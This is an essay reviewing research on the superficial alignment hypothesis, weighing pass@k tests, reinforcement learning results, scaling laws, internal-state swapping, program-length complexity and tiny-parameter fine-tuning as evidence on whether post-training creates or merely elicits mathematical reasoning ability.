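Fine-tuning most clearly adds something a base model lacked when it teaches new facts. Grade-school mathematics needs hardly any new facts, so GSM8K scores may have risen because the models could already solve most of the problems some of the time and more examples made them succeed more often.

The strongest evidence for this reading comes from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on up to 960,000 synthetic problems. After only 7,500 examples, the model's first answers were mostly wrong, but it usually gave a correct answer at least once in 256 attempts.

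| | First answer correct | At least one of 256 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5% | 97.7% |
| MATH | 7.9% | 72.0% |

With more data, first-answer accuracy rose to 82.6% on GSM8K and 40.6% on MATH, while pass@256, which Li and colleagues seem to have tracked on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, changed only slightly. They concluded that the limit of a model's ability stays fairly constant and that extra data mainly makes its correct answers more dependable. MATH is the better test of this claim because pass@256 started near 100% on GSM8K, leaving it little room to rise.

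### How reliability alone can produce a steady rise

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it solves an n-step problem with probability p^n. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 halves the error rate per step and lifts accuracy on a ten-step problem from 35% to 60%, even though the model hasn't learned a new kind of step.

Li and colleagues estimate p on GSM8K for 7,500, 120,000 and 960,000 examples, which helps show how p rises. They also had GPT-4 Turbo find the first wrong step in the model's solutions, and the table gives that step's average position as a share of the solution's length. The accuracy on eight-step problems is calculated from p.

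| Examples | Step accuracy (p) | Eight-step problems (calculated) | Position of first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 78.9% | 15% | 67% |
| 120,000 | 89.7% | 42% | 84% |
| 960,000 | 94.2% | 62% | 91% |

In both intervals, each doubling of the data reduces the share of wrong steps by 16 or 17% and raises calculated accuracy on eight-step problems by 6.7 points, so accuracy grows log-linearly with data. Three estimates can't establish a law, but they show how a steady drop in slips could produce the kind of curve that critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis interpret as a growing skill.

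The same model explains the flat pass@256. With 256 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p^n)^256. For a ten-step problem, this gives:

| Step accuracy (p) | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 22% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 79% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | 100% |
| 95% | 60% | 100% |

Above a step accuracy of 70%, pass@256 is already near 100% and can barely rise, while most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy is still to come, as Li and colleagues found. But as step accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, pass@256 climbs from 22% to nearly 100%, even though the model is only making fewer mistakes. A rise in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability, because it could also come from better use of steps the model could already take.

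Real mistakes aren't independent. A model with a misconception may fail the same step every time, in which case extra attempts won't help. The 28% of MATH problems that the 7B model never solved in 256 attempts probably include many such cases.

### Longer problems and kinds of mistake

Accuracy on the longest problems was lower than this formula predicted, and Li and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few of them. They resampled the 960,000 examples to include more long solutions. Accuracy on the hard problems improved considerably, while accuracy on the easy ones hardly changed.

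If performance depended only on the error rate per step, this change in the mix should have made little difference. Models seem to need separate practice on long problems, perhaps to learn to keep track of several intermediate results. This is modest evidence that the extra data taught more than how to avoid errors in single steps.

Li and colleagues also found that calculation errors on GSM8K fell faster than reasoning errors, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues attributed the gains in the 2024 scaling experiment to better reasoning. These findings may not conflict, because the two groups classified errors differently. Li and colleagues count a wrong analysis of how quantities relate as a calculation error. If a model doubled Natalia's 48 clips instead of halving them, they would probably call it a calculation error, while Raghavendra and colleagues would call it a reasoning error. Li and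 colleagues also measured each type as a share of the mistakes, so the share of reasoning errors could grow even as those errors became rarer.

### Objections to the 256-attempt test

The model that solved 97.7% of GSM8K problems had already been fine-tuned on 7,500 examples, so it wasn't a base model. Li and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work for the claim that fine-tuning doesn't enhance capabilities, but that assumes much of what is in dispute. The 2024 mathematics curves end at 7,500 examples, where this test begins, so the flat pass@256 is evidence about gains beyond the range of those curves. It can't show whether the model could have solved the same problems after 100 examples, or after none.

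A base model's correct answers could also be luck. GSM8K answers are usually small whole numbers, and if faulty reasoning reaches the right one once in 100 attempts, 256 attempts will include a success 92% of the time. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) manually checked the reasoning on GSM8K problems that an untuned base model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning behind it. On the much harder AIME 2024, the same was true of five of six such problems, after excluding one unclear case.

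These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for most of the GSM8K result. They also partly answer the first objection, since the base model had received no fine-tuning. The MATH result is less certain, because correct answers to harder problems more often come from flawed reasoning.

Pass@k can rise substantially, as it did in the repetition experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues. But the model in that experiment had also learned to finish far more of its answers.

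### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Pass@k has become the main evidence in a wider argument about whether post-training can extend a model's abilities. Most of that argument concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's sampled answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yue and colleagues compared models trained this way with their base models across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

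Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes good solutions easier to sample without adding new ones, and that it narrows the range of problems a model can solve. Their paper was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

The result is weaker evidence about supervised fine-tuning than people sometimes assume. Yue and colleagues also tested a 7B model fine-tuned on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and it kept solving clearly more problems than its base model as the number of attempts grew. They interpret this as the student learning new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. Li and colleagues' data also came from a stronger teacher, but their pass@256 barely changed. DeepSeek-R1's solutions may have added more because they are much longer and often go back over earlier steps.

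Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts right answers that base models reach through bad reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, a 32B model trained with reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024. This is hard to reconcile with the hand checks, which found at least one valid solution for most of the hard problems the base model answered correctly. However, the hand checks covered few problems, and the automated judge may have been stricter about incomplete reasoning.

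Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding final answers should improve reasoning. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model samples a group of solutions to one problem. Each solution gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely. Let c be the share of solutions with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. The expected advantages in a large group are:

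- correct reasoning: (1 − c)(α − β)/σ
- flawed reasoning: −c(α − β)/σ

As long as α is larger than β, training favours correct reasoning without checking the reasoning itself. But if c is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The argument explains how a model comes to use sound reasoning more often, which fits fairly well with the view that training makes the use of an existing ability more reliable.

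Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model learns nothing from a problem if every solution in a group fails, because all the rewards then equal the average and every advantage is zero. They had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems just out of the student's reach, fine-tuned the student on them, and then applied reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. On average across five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

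So a few dozen worked solutions, followed by much more practice, let the model solve problems it had failed to solve in 256 attempts. A critic of the superficial alignment hypothesis can call this a new ability. A defender can reply that nobody learns competition mathematics from 60 examples, so the model must have had most of it already. *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, also from 2026, reports a similar gap on 90 AIME problems. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a pass@256 of 57.8% before training, 60.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning (a gain of two problems) and 70.0% with a teacher's guidance.

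An average score can hide both gains and losses. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), some problems that a base model failed 256 times became solvable during reinforcement learning, while others stopped being solvable. Chance alone can produce this pattern. A problem that a model solves once in 500 attempts on average will go unsolved in 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so it may well seem newly solvable on a second test without training. A more persuasive result is that training only on the problems with no successes in eight attempts raised overall pass@256 on difficult benchmarks.

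*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Models tend to rely on features they already have, so easy problems improve most. Training on hard problems can extend what a model solves, but it also makes the model forget some easy ones. Pass@k can rise where the model forgets little, as on tasks unlike the training data, but forgetting can hide the gains in heavily trained domains.

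### A small number of decisions

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined individual solutions to locate the gain from reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained by reinforcement learning. On 120 AIME problems, the trained copy solved 19.3% on a single attempt, against 10.0% for the base model, but its lead disappeared when each model had 256 attempts per problem (61.4% against 61.6%).

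They then let the base model write the solutions, but wherever its top choice for the next token differed from the trained copy's, they used the trained copy's choice. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained copy's usual opening, recovered 35% alone.

The base model's 96% share of the text is weaker evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis than it looks, because the mixed solutions averaged over 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% is about 250 decisions in each. Simple rules couldn't reproduce those decisions. The trained copy often writes "Wait" before checking a result, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" after certain formulas cut its accuracy to 4.5%. Apparently the placement of the checks matters a great deal, and the base model couldn't determine where to put them.

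The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained copy, but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The trained copy had become repetitive, with about three different openings in 16 solutions, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. The mixture kept more of the base model's variety. A trained model's own pass@k can therefore understate what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created new lines of reasoning, because no finite number of attempts can reveal everything a model might write.

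### A scaling law with a head start

If pass@k can't cleanly separate old abilities from new ones, a model that lets pretraining and fine-tuning contribute by degrees may be more useful. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, proposed the rectified scaling law, which Qin and colleagues later fitted to errors on mathematics problems. In its original form, it predicts the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out responses:

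loss = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

E is again the floor, and D_l, the "pre-learned data size", is the head start from pretraining. D now counts fine-tuning examples instead of tokens. Because the formula adds D_l to D^β rather than to D, the head start is equivalent to D_l^(1/β) examples.

While D^β is much smaller than D_l, adding examples hardly changes the denominator, and the loss falls slowly. Once D^β is much larger, D_l hardly matters and the formula becomes an ordinary power law with a floor. Take an invented case with D_l = 100 and β = 0.5, where the head start is worth 10,000 examples:

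| Examples | D^β | Fall in the loss above E when the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 27% |

The fall per doubling approaches 29%, the value for a pure power law with this exponent.

Lin and colleagues tested the law by fine-tuning 30 models of up to 7 billion parameters for translation, summarisation and instruction following, on 200 to 1.6 million examples. They found the slow early phase that the law predicts. An older law with the same number of constants can't describe this phase, because its curve can only get flatter on logarithmic axes. The older law's average error was 0.036, compared with 0.007 for the new one.

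The formula gives the superficial alignment hypothesis a fairly exact meaning. Before fine-tuning, the loss is B/D_l + E, so fine-tuning can remove at most B/D_l. If D_l is very large, pretraining has already provided nearly all of the ability the task requires, but if D_l is small, much of the improvement must come from the fine-tuning data. The same model can have a large D_l on one task and a small one on another.

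However, D_l is a fitted constant, and nobody has measured the head start separately. The law also describes loss, which can behave differently from accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics rose quickly at first, gaining 27 points from the first 1,000 examples. Loss averages over every token in a response, but learning to write in steps or to finish may change only a few tokens and still change many final answers. A fit to the law also doesn't show whether a model has learned a new skill or uses an old one more reliably, since both would lower the loss.

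### Swapping internal states between models

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked inside six base models and their post-trained versions to find out whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. In one test, the models had to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true or false.

Laubrock first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to tell true statements from false ones. The scores below measure how well the probe and the models' own answers separated true from false. Zero is chance, 4.54 is the highest possible score, and a negative score means the model tended to get true and false the wrong way round.

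| | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the base model | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Base model's answers | 0.80 | −0.88 |
| Answers after supervised fine-tuning | 3.36 | 4.54 |

The base models' internal states encoded whether each statement was true, but the models made little or no use of this information when answering. Supervised fine-tuning largely fixed this. This is a very clear case of elicitation, but it made the answers more correct, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

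To find where the change happened, Laubrock ran the fine-tuned model on a statement, saved its internal states at one layer, and copied some of them into the base model as it processed the same statement. Halfway through the network, replacing only the states at the few tokens after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, made the base models do as well as the fine-tuned ones. Replacing the states of the statement itself at that depth had no effect in Apertus and produced only part of the improvement in OLMo 2.

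Earlier in the network, the two models differed. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned states of the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12 of 32, whereas in Apertus they transferred at most 23% at any layer. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, as well as how it answers. Laubrock thinks the results on how models represent a text are largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, but stresses that the change isn't confined to the last stages of processing.

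Post-training can also make a model worse at using what it represents. On average, it lowered the models' ability to say whether a person or an AI had written a text, although probes could distinguish the two. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 contained thousands of requests to judge whether statements were true, but a search found none to judge authorship. When Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts along with ordinary conversations, the model became good at recognising AI-written newspaper articles but did worse than chance on chat messages. It had learned from the examples which features to rely on, and in chats those features indicated the wrong answer.

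These were one-word judgments, whereas a GSM8K solution takes many steps. Researchers could still apply the same method to the 2024 curves by swapping states between copies of Llama-3-8B tuned on 100 and 7,500 problems. If the better copy's states helped mainly at the tokens where the model chooses its next step, the additional examples would mostly have improved how the model uses what it already represents. If its states for the problem text produced much of the gain, the examples would also have changed how the model represents the problem.

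## How to define "superficial" so that evidence can test it

The 2024 results refute the claim that a small number of examples saturates performance on mathematics. Zhou and colleagues didn't quite make that claim, and what they wrote is too vague for any curve to refute. Several groups have since tried to define "superficial" so that experiments can test it. Their tests give conflicting results for the same benchmark, GSM8K, because some measure how much a model has to change and others measure where the change happens.

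### The refutation, premise by premise

The argument against the hypothesis has a simple form:

1. If the hypothesis is true, a small number of examples saturates a model's performance on a task.
2. On mathematics and multi-hop questions, a small number of examples doesn't saturate performance.
3. So the hypothesis is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the evidence for premise 2 is good, at least for the Llama and Mistral models in the 2024 experiment. Premise 1 is the weak point. An early forum piece, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, used the same form of argument. It called the hypothesis vague but argued that, whatever the hypothesis means, it must be false if its corollary is. This argument works against the corollary as Zhou and colleagues wrote it, but not against a stronger statement that they didn't make.

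Raghavendra and colleagues attribute three claims to the hypothesis, and two of them are clearly stronger than the original text.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Raghavendra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of knowledge | Pretraining, "almost entirely" | Pretraining, "entirely" |
| Role of later training | Teaches which formats to use with users | Is largely about style and teaches no new capabilities |
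| Examples needed | A rather small set can "sufficiently tune" a model | A small number can "saturate" performance on a given task |

The 2024 paper's abstract uses the weaker phrase "almost all", so "entirely" may only be shorthand. A handful of new facts can disprove "entirely" but not "almost all".

Unlike "saturate", "sufficiently" depends on a purpose. According to the fitted curve, Llama-3-8B reaches 57% of its final GSM8K accuracy with 100 problems and 77% with 1,000. Accuracy hasn't saturated at either point, but either level might be sufficient for someone who needs only a rough solver.

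The hypothesis might be true even if its corollary is false. Zhou and colleagues derive the corollary from the hypothesis "and" the idea that alignment is largely about learning style. If that idea is a separate assumption, it could be false instead of the hypothesis.

Raghavendra and colleagues draw more cautious conclusions than the bare argument suggests. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", and write that in post-training models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". A defender of the hypothesis could accept the second possibility without giving up much.

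### Does the hypothesis cover only chat?

The rest of the LIMA paper makes it hard for a defender to dismiss GSM8K as irrelevant on the grounds that the hypothesis concerned formats for "interacting with users". Its abstract concludes that "almost all knowledge in large language models is learned during pretraining", with no restriction to chat. It also describes the later stages of training as aligning a model to "end tasks and user preferences", and solving word problems is an end task.

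The defence therefore works for the corollary about small datasets, which Zhou and colleagues tested only on chat, but not for the general claim about where knowledge comes from. If "alignment" refers only to the part of post-training that changes format, the hypothesis also becomes nearly true by definition and can't help a developer predict the effects of training on mathematics. Even then, it is hard to reconcile with the instruction-following results, where scores kept rising on requirements that are plainly about format.

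### Lambert's version

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for the open model Tülu 3, accepts most of the claim about pretraining but rejects the word "superficial". In Interconnects, he compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start each year with a new chassis, but the best teams gain more from improvements during the season than from the change of chassis. He cites OLMoE Instruct, whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining unchanged.

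Lambert calls this view elicitation, meaning that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviour already in the base model. In the newsletter, Lambert introduces the superficial alignment hypothesis as another name for the same theory, then calls the hypothesis wrong a few paragraphs later. The two statements are consistent if Lambert is objecting to the implication that the effect of post-training is small. Lambert points out that a base model trained by reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long reasoning and then score higher on many other reasoning tests, which is a large change even if the ability was already latent.

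Lambert accepts that the 2024 study shows post-training can teach new skills, but argues that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new and often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. That assumption makes the theory difficult to test, since a supporter can credit almost any success to pretraining. A better argument for the theory is efficiency, because reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can produce much higher scores than one project achieved by fine-tuning models on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples. A few thousand problems seem too few to teach the whole ability.

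The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (first released in 2025), adds that the hypothesis "breaks down further" as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning. Lambert now expects the elicitation theory to hold only for lighter post-training. For DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on scaling reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. But compute is an uncertain guide to how much a model has learned, because a long run that uses a lot of it may change the model very little.

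### Counting bits instead of examples

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the size of the change directly. They define a task by its possible inputs, how likely each input is, and a rule for scoring outputs. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems and a correct answer scores 1. The complexity of task T at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

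C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Such a program has to contain everything it needs. To solve 90% of word problems, it must be able to read English, plan a solution and calculate. The second definition lets the program use the weights θ of a language model, without counting their length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The amount of information a model contains about a task at a given score is the difference between the task's complexity without the model and its complexity with it. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a model but simple with a pretrained one.

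This puts evidence that had seemed unrelated on a single scale, because every way of adapting a model becomes a program.

| Method | What the program contains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | Compressed examples and code to train on them | Bits of compressed text |
| Small weight changes | Values of a few added parameters | Usually 16 bits per parameter |
| Prompting | A compressed prompt with solved examples or instructions | Bits of compressed text |

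The language model compresses each piece of text to −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model gives that text. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway therefore take few bits. The researchers also count the Python script that runs everything, but not standard software libraries.

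### Cheap scores and expensive last points

Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs are mostly prompts. If this one is too, its script takes up 3,704 of those bits, leaving about 80 bytes for the compressed prompt. Gaining another 6.2 points, to reach 78.4%, took a program of about 151 kilobytes, which is about 275 times as long.

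Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the 2024 study by pointing out that the target score is part of their definition, so a task can be simple at 72% and complex at 85%. A curve that keeps rising shows that higher scores require more information, but a good score may still require very little. They concede that even their largest programs hardly improved on 78.4%, so saturating the task may take far more information.

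The reply is good, but it changes the question. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of the GSM8K dataset at about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or less than 4 megabytes, while Llama-3-8B's parameters take up about 16 gigabytes. By this measure, even the largest training set on the 2024 mathematics curve is a short program, and the rise to 62% becomes evidence *for* the hypothesis. Raghavendra and colleagues asked whether a few examples do as well as several thousand, whereas the new definition only requires that several thousand examples be small compared with what the model already contains, which they obviously are.

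The study also compares models before and after post-training. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, the best GSM8K score (67.6%) took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, increasing the program's length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. They note that the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the effect.

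Post-training also raised the best score they could find, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. Perhaps an undiscovered program could get the pretrained model to 82.8% as well, but the measured gain is more than a reduction in the length of the program needed to reach the same score. SmolLM3's post-training was also large, using 37.5 billion tokens, about 50,000 times as many as LIMA's.

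### What result could refute the new definition?

Experiments of this kind can show that a task is simple, by finding a short program that performs it, but they can't show that a task is complex. No general procedure can find the shortest program, so every measured length is only an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining a few training examples with a few adjustable parameters. This didn't work, and they can't tell whether their programs were already close to the shortest possible or the method was poor.

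They also couldn't measure how complex the tasks are without a model. A randomly initialised Olmo3-7B never got above 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained one reached 67.6%. This strongly suggests that pretraining matters, but it doesn't prove that no short standalone program for the tasks exists.

One result is close to a counterexample. Before post-training, SmolLM3's GSM8K score levelled off only when programs reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is about the size of three billion 16-bit parameters, so the best program was apparently a complete new set of weights. Because a program that large could run without the pretrained model, the measurements show no saving from having the model at that score. Someone may well find a shorter program, but the definition includes no rule for when to conclude that none exists.

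"Short" and "high" also have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a threshold and study the whole trade-off. The threshold can decide whether a task counts as superficial. Suppose a task qualifies when a program of up to 1 megabyte reaches the best known score. For the pretrained Olmo3-7B, mathematics qualifies at about 0.6 megabytes, but instruction following needs about 3.1 and does not, although it is much closer to what LIMA was about. With a limit of 10 megabytes, both qualify. And because the claim is only that *many* tasks become simple, failure on one task would not refute it.

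The length of a program also doesn't show what kind of information it contains. Earlier fine-tuning experiments taught a model more than 7,500 facts it hadn't known. If each answer were one of a thousand equally likely options, specifying it would take about 10 bits, and specifying all of them would take about 9 kilobytes. That is far shorter than the program that brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, but it would consist entirely of knowledge that pretraining hadn't supplied. Task complexity therefore can't test the original claim about knowledge.

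A program's length also doesn't measure how much training it takes to find the program. The small weight changes in the study came from training on 395,000 problems, but only the finished parameters counted toward the length. A short program is therefore no evidence that a few examples are enough to find it, which is what the corollary is about.

The one-sidedness matters less for safety. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using the measure to ask whether releasing a model's weights makes a dangerous task easier. Finding one short program that works is enough to show a problem, whether or not a shorter one exists.

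### Changing only the output layer

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition in which knowledge is superficial if a change to the model's last layer can capture it. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector h, and the output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. The researchers froze the earlier layers and trained a correction ΔW to make the base model's scores, (W + ΔW)h, imitate those of an aligned version of the same model. Such a correction can make a response open with "To find the total cost", but it can't change what the earlier layers compute from a given text.

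They tested Llama-2 base models against their official chat versions on GSM8K.

| | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Base model with corrected output layer | 14.0% | 22.6% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 32.4% |
| Share of the gain recovered | 53% | 62% |

The model with the corrected output layer did as well as the chat version on tests of harmful and toxic responses. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge makes up a large part of alignment but that reasoning needs more. In one problem, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The corrected model set out all three purchases correctly but gave the total as $894 instead of $694, an error the chat version avoided.

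The correction recovered more than half of a gain in mathematics by changing the model's choice of words while leaving its internal processing unchanged. But those words also led the model to work in steps, so the correction changed its procedure as well as its surface format.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to restrict "superficial" to what an output layer can capture. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B, the resulting programs were neither short nor accurate. Chen and colleagues' finding does show that the difference between the base and chat models wasn't only in how the base model turned its final internal state into words. It doesn't show that the missing 40% or so required much new information, because a tiny change can still need to happen deep in the network. Their test could also have had the opposite result, since they would have had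 to call the gain on GSM8K superficial if the corrected model had matched the chat version.

### Thirteen trained parameters

The most striking evidence for the hypothesis comes from very small weight changes. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a method called TinyLoRA, which adjusts each weight matrix W as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

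U, Σ and V describe the directions in which W already acts most strongly, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many parts of the network can share. With 13 numbers at 16 bits each, the whole update takes 26 bytes.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in this way, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
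|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model. (Vergara-Browne and colleagues would also count the script that applies the update, which would add about a kilobyte.) Morris and colleagues offer an explanation very close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. They suggest that the model has stored the knowledge it needs and that only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

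However, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so the result is weak evidence about what the model learned in *pretraining*. The starting score is also uncertain. In another table in the same paper, which uses a baseline from other researchers, the model solves 88.2% of GSM8K before the paper's training. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from answering in the way the test expected.

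The results on harder problems are more convincing. Training just 13 parameters on difficult problems raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Training all 7.6 billion parameters gave 55.2%.

Llama models responded less, barely improving with fewer than five trained parameters and reaching 85% on GSM8K with about 500. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, the update might be helping the model recall familiar problems more than reason about new ones, though a defender of superficial alignment could say that this exposure still counts as pretraining.

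The gap between the two training methods matters for the 2024 curves, which came entirely from supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did to reach the same performance. They think this is because a model that learns from demonstrations has to absorb every detail of the text, including wording irrelevant to the answer. In reinforcement learning, each attempt is marked right or wrong, so the reward carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K runs used four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three epochs, for a total of 90,000 attempts and at most about 11 kilobytes of feedback.

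If this is right, accuracy in the 2024 experiment may have risen slowly partly because demonstrations are an inefficient way to bring out an ability. The slow rise would then be weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill, though nobody has tested this explanation on those curves. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, also warn that it is too coarse to treat supervised fine-tuning as imitation and reinforcement learning as discovery.

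*Label-free steering* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion as TinyLoRA. Researchers trained one added vector per layer by reinforcement learning and matched full training. The model adds the same vector for every problem, so the vector can't supply anything specific to one problem.

A small change in weights can cause a large change in behaviour. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compared the effect of real training updates on a model's predictions with that of random changes of the same size. In several released models, reinforcement learning had moved the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size, but its effect was roughly 400 to 1,500 times that of a random change. Supervised fine-tuning had moved them by about 15%, but its effect was only about five times that of a random change. A definition based on the size of the weight change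 would make reinforcement learning look far more superficial than supervised fine-tuning, even though Lambert considers reinforcement learning the clearest case of post-training that *isn't* superficial.

### A version that could fail

A testable version of the corollary would specify the task, the base model, the target and the number of examples in advance. One example would be the claim that 1,000 well-chosen examples, repeated as often as necessary, give a base model at least 80% of the improvement in mathematics that any amount of supervised fine-tuning can give it. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but anyone could check the claim.

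Ding and colleagues came close to such a test when they fine-tuned two models on up to 889,000 worked solutions. Qwen2.5-7B got 88% of its gain from the first 1,000 examples, and Llama-3.2-3B got 34%. The claim holds for the Qwen model but is far from true for the Llama model, so it is false as a general rule about pretrained language models.
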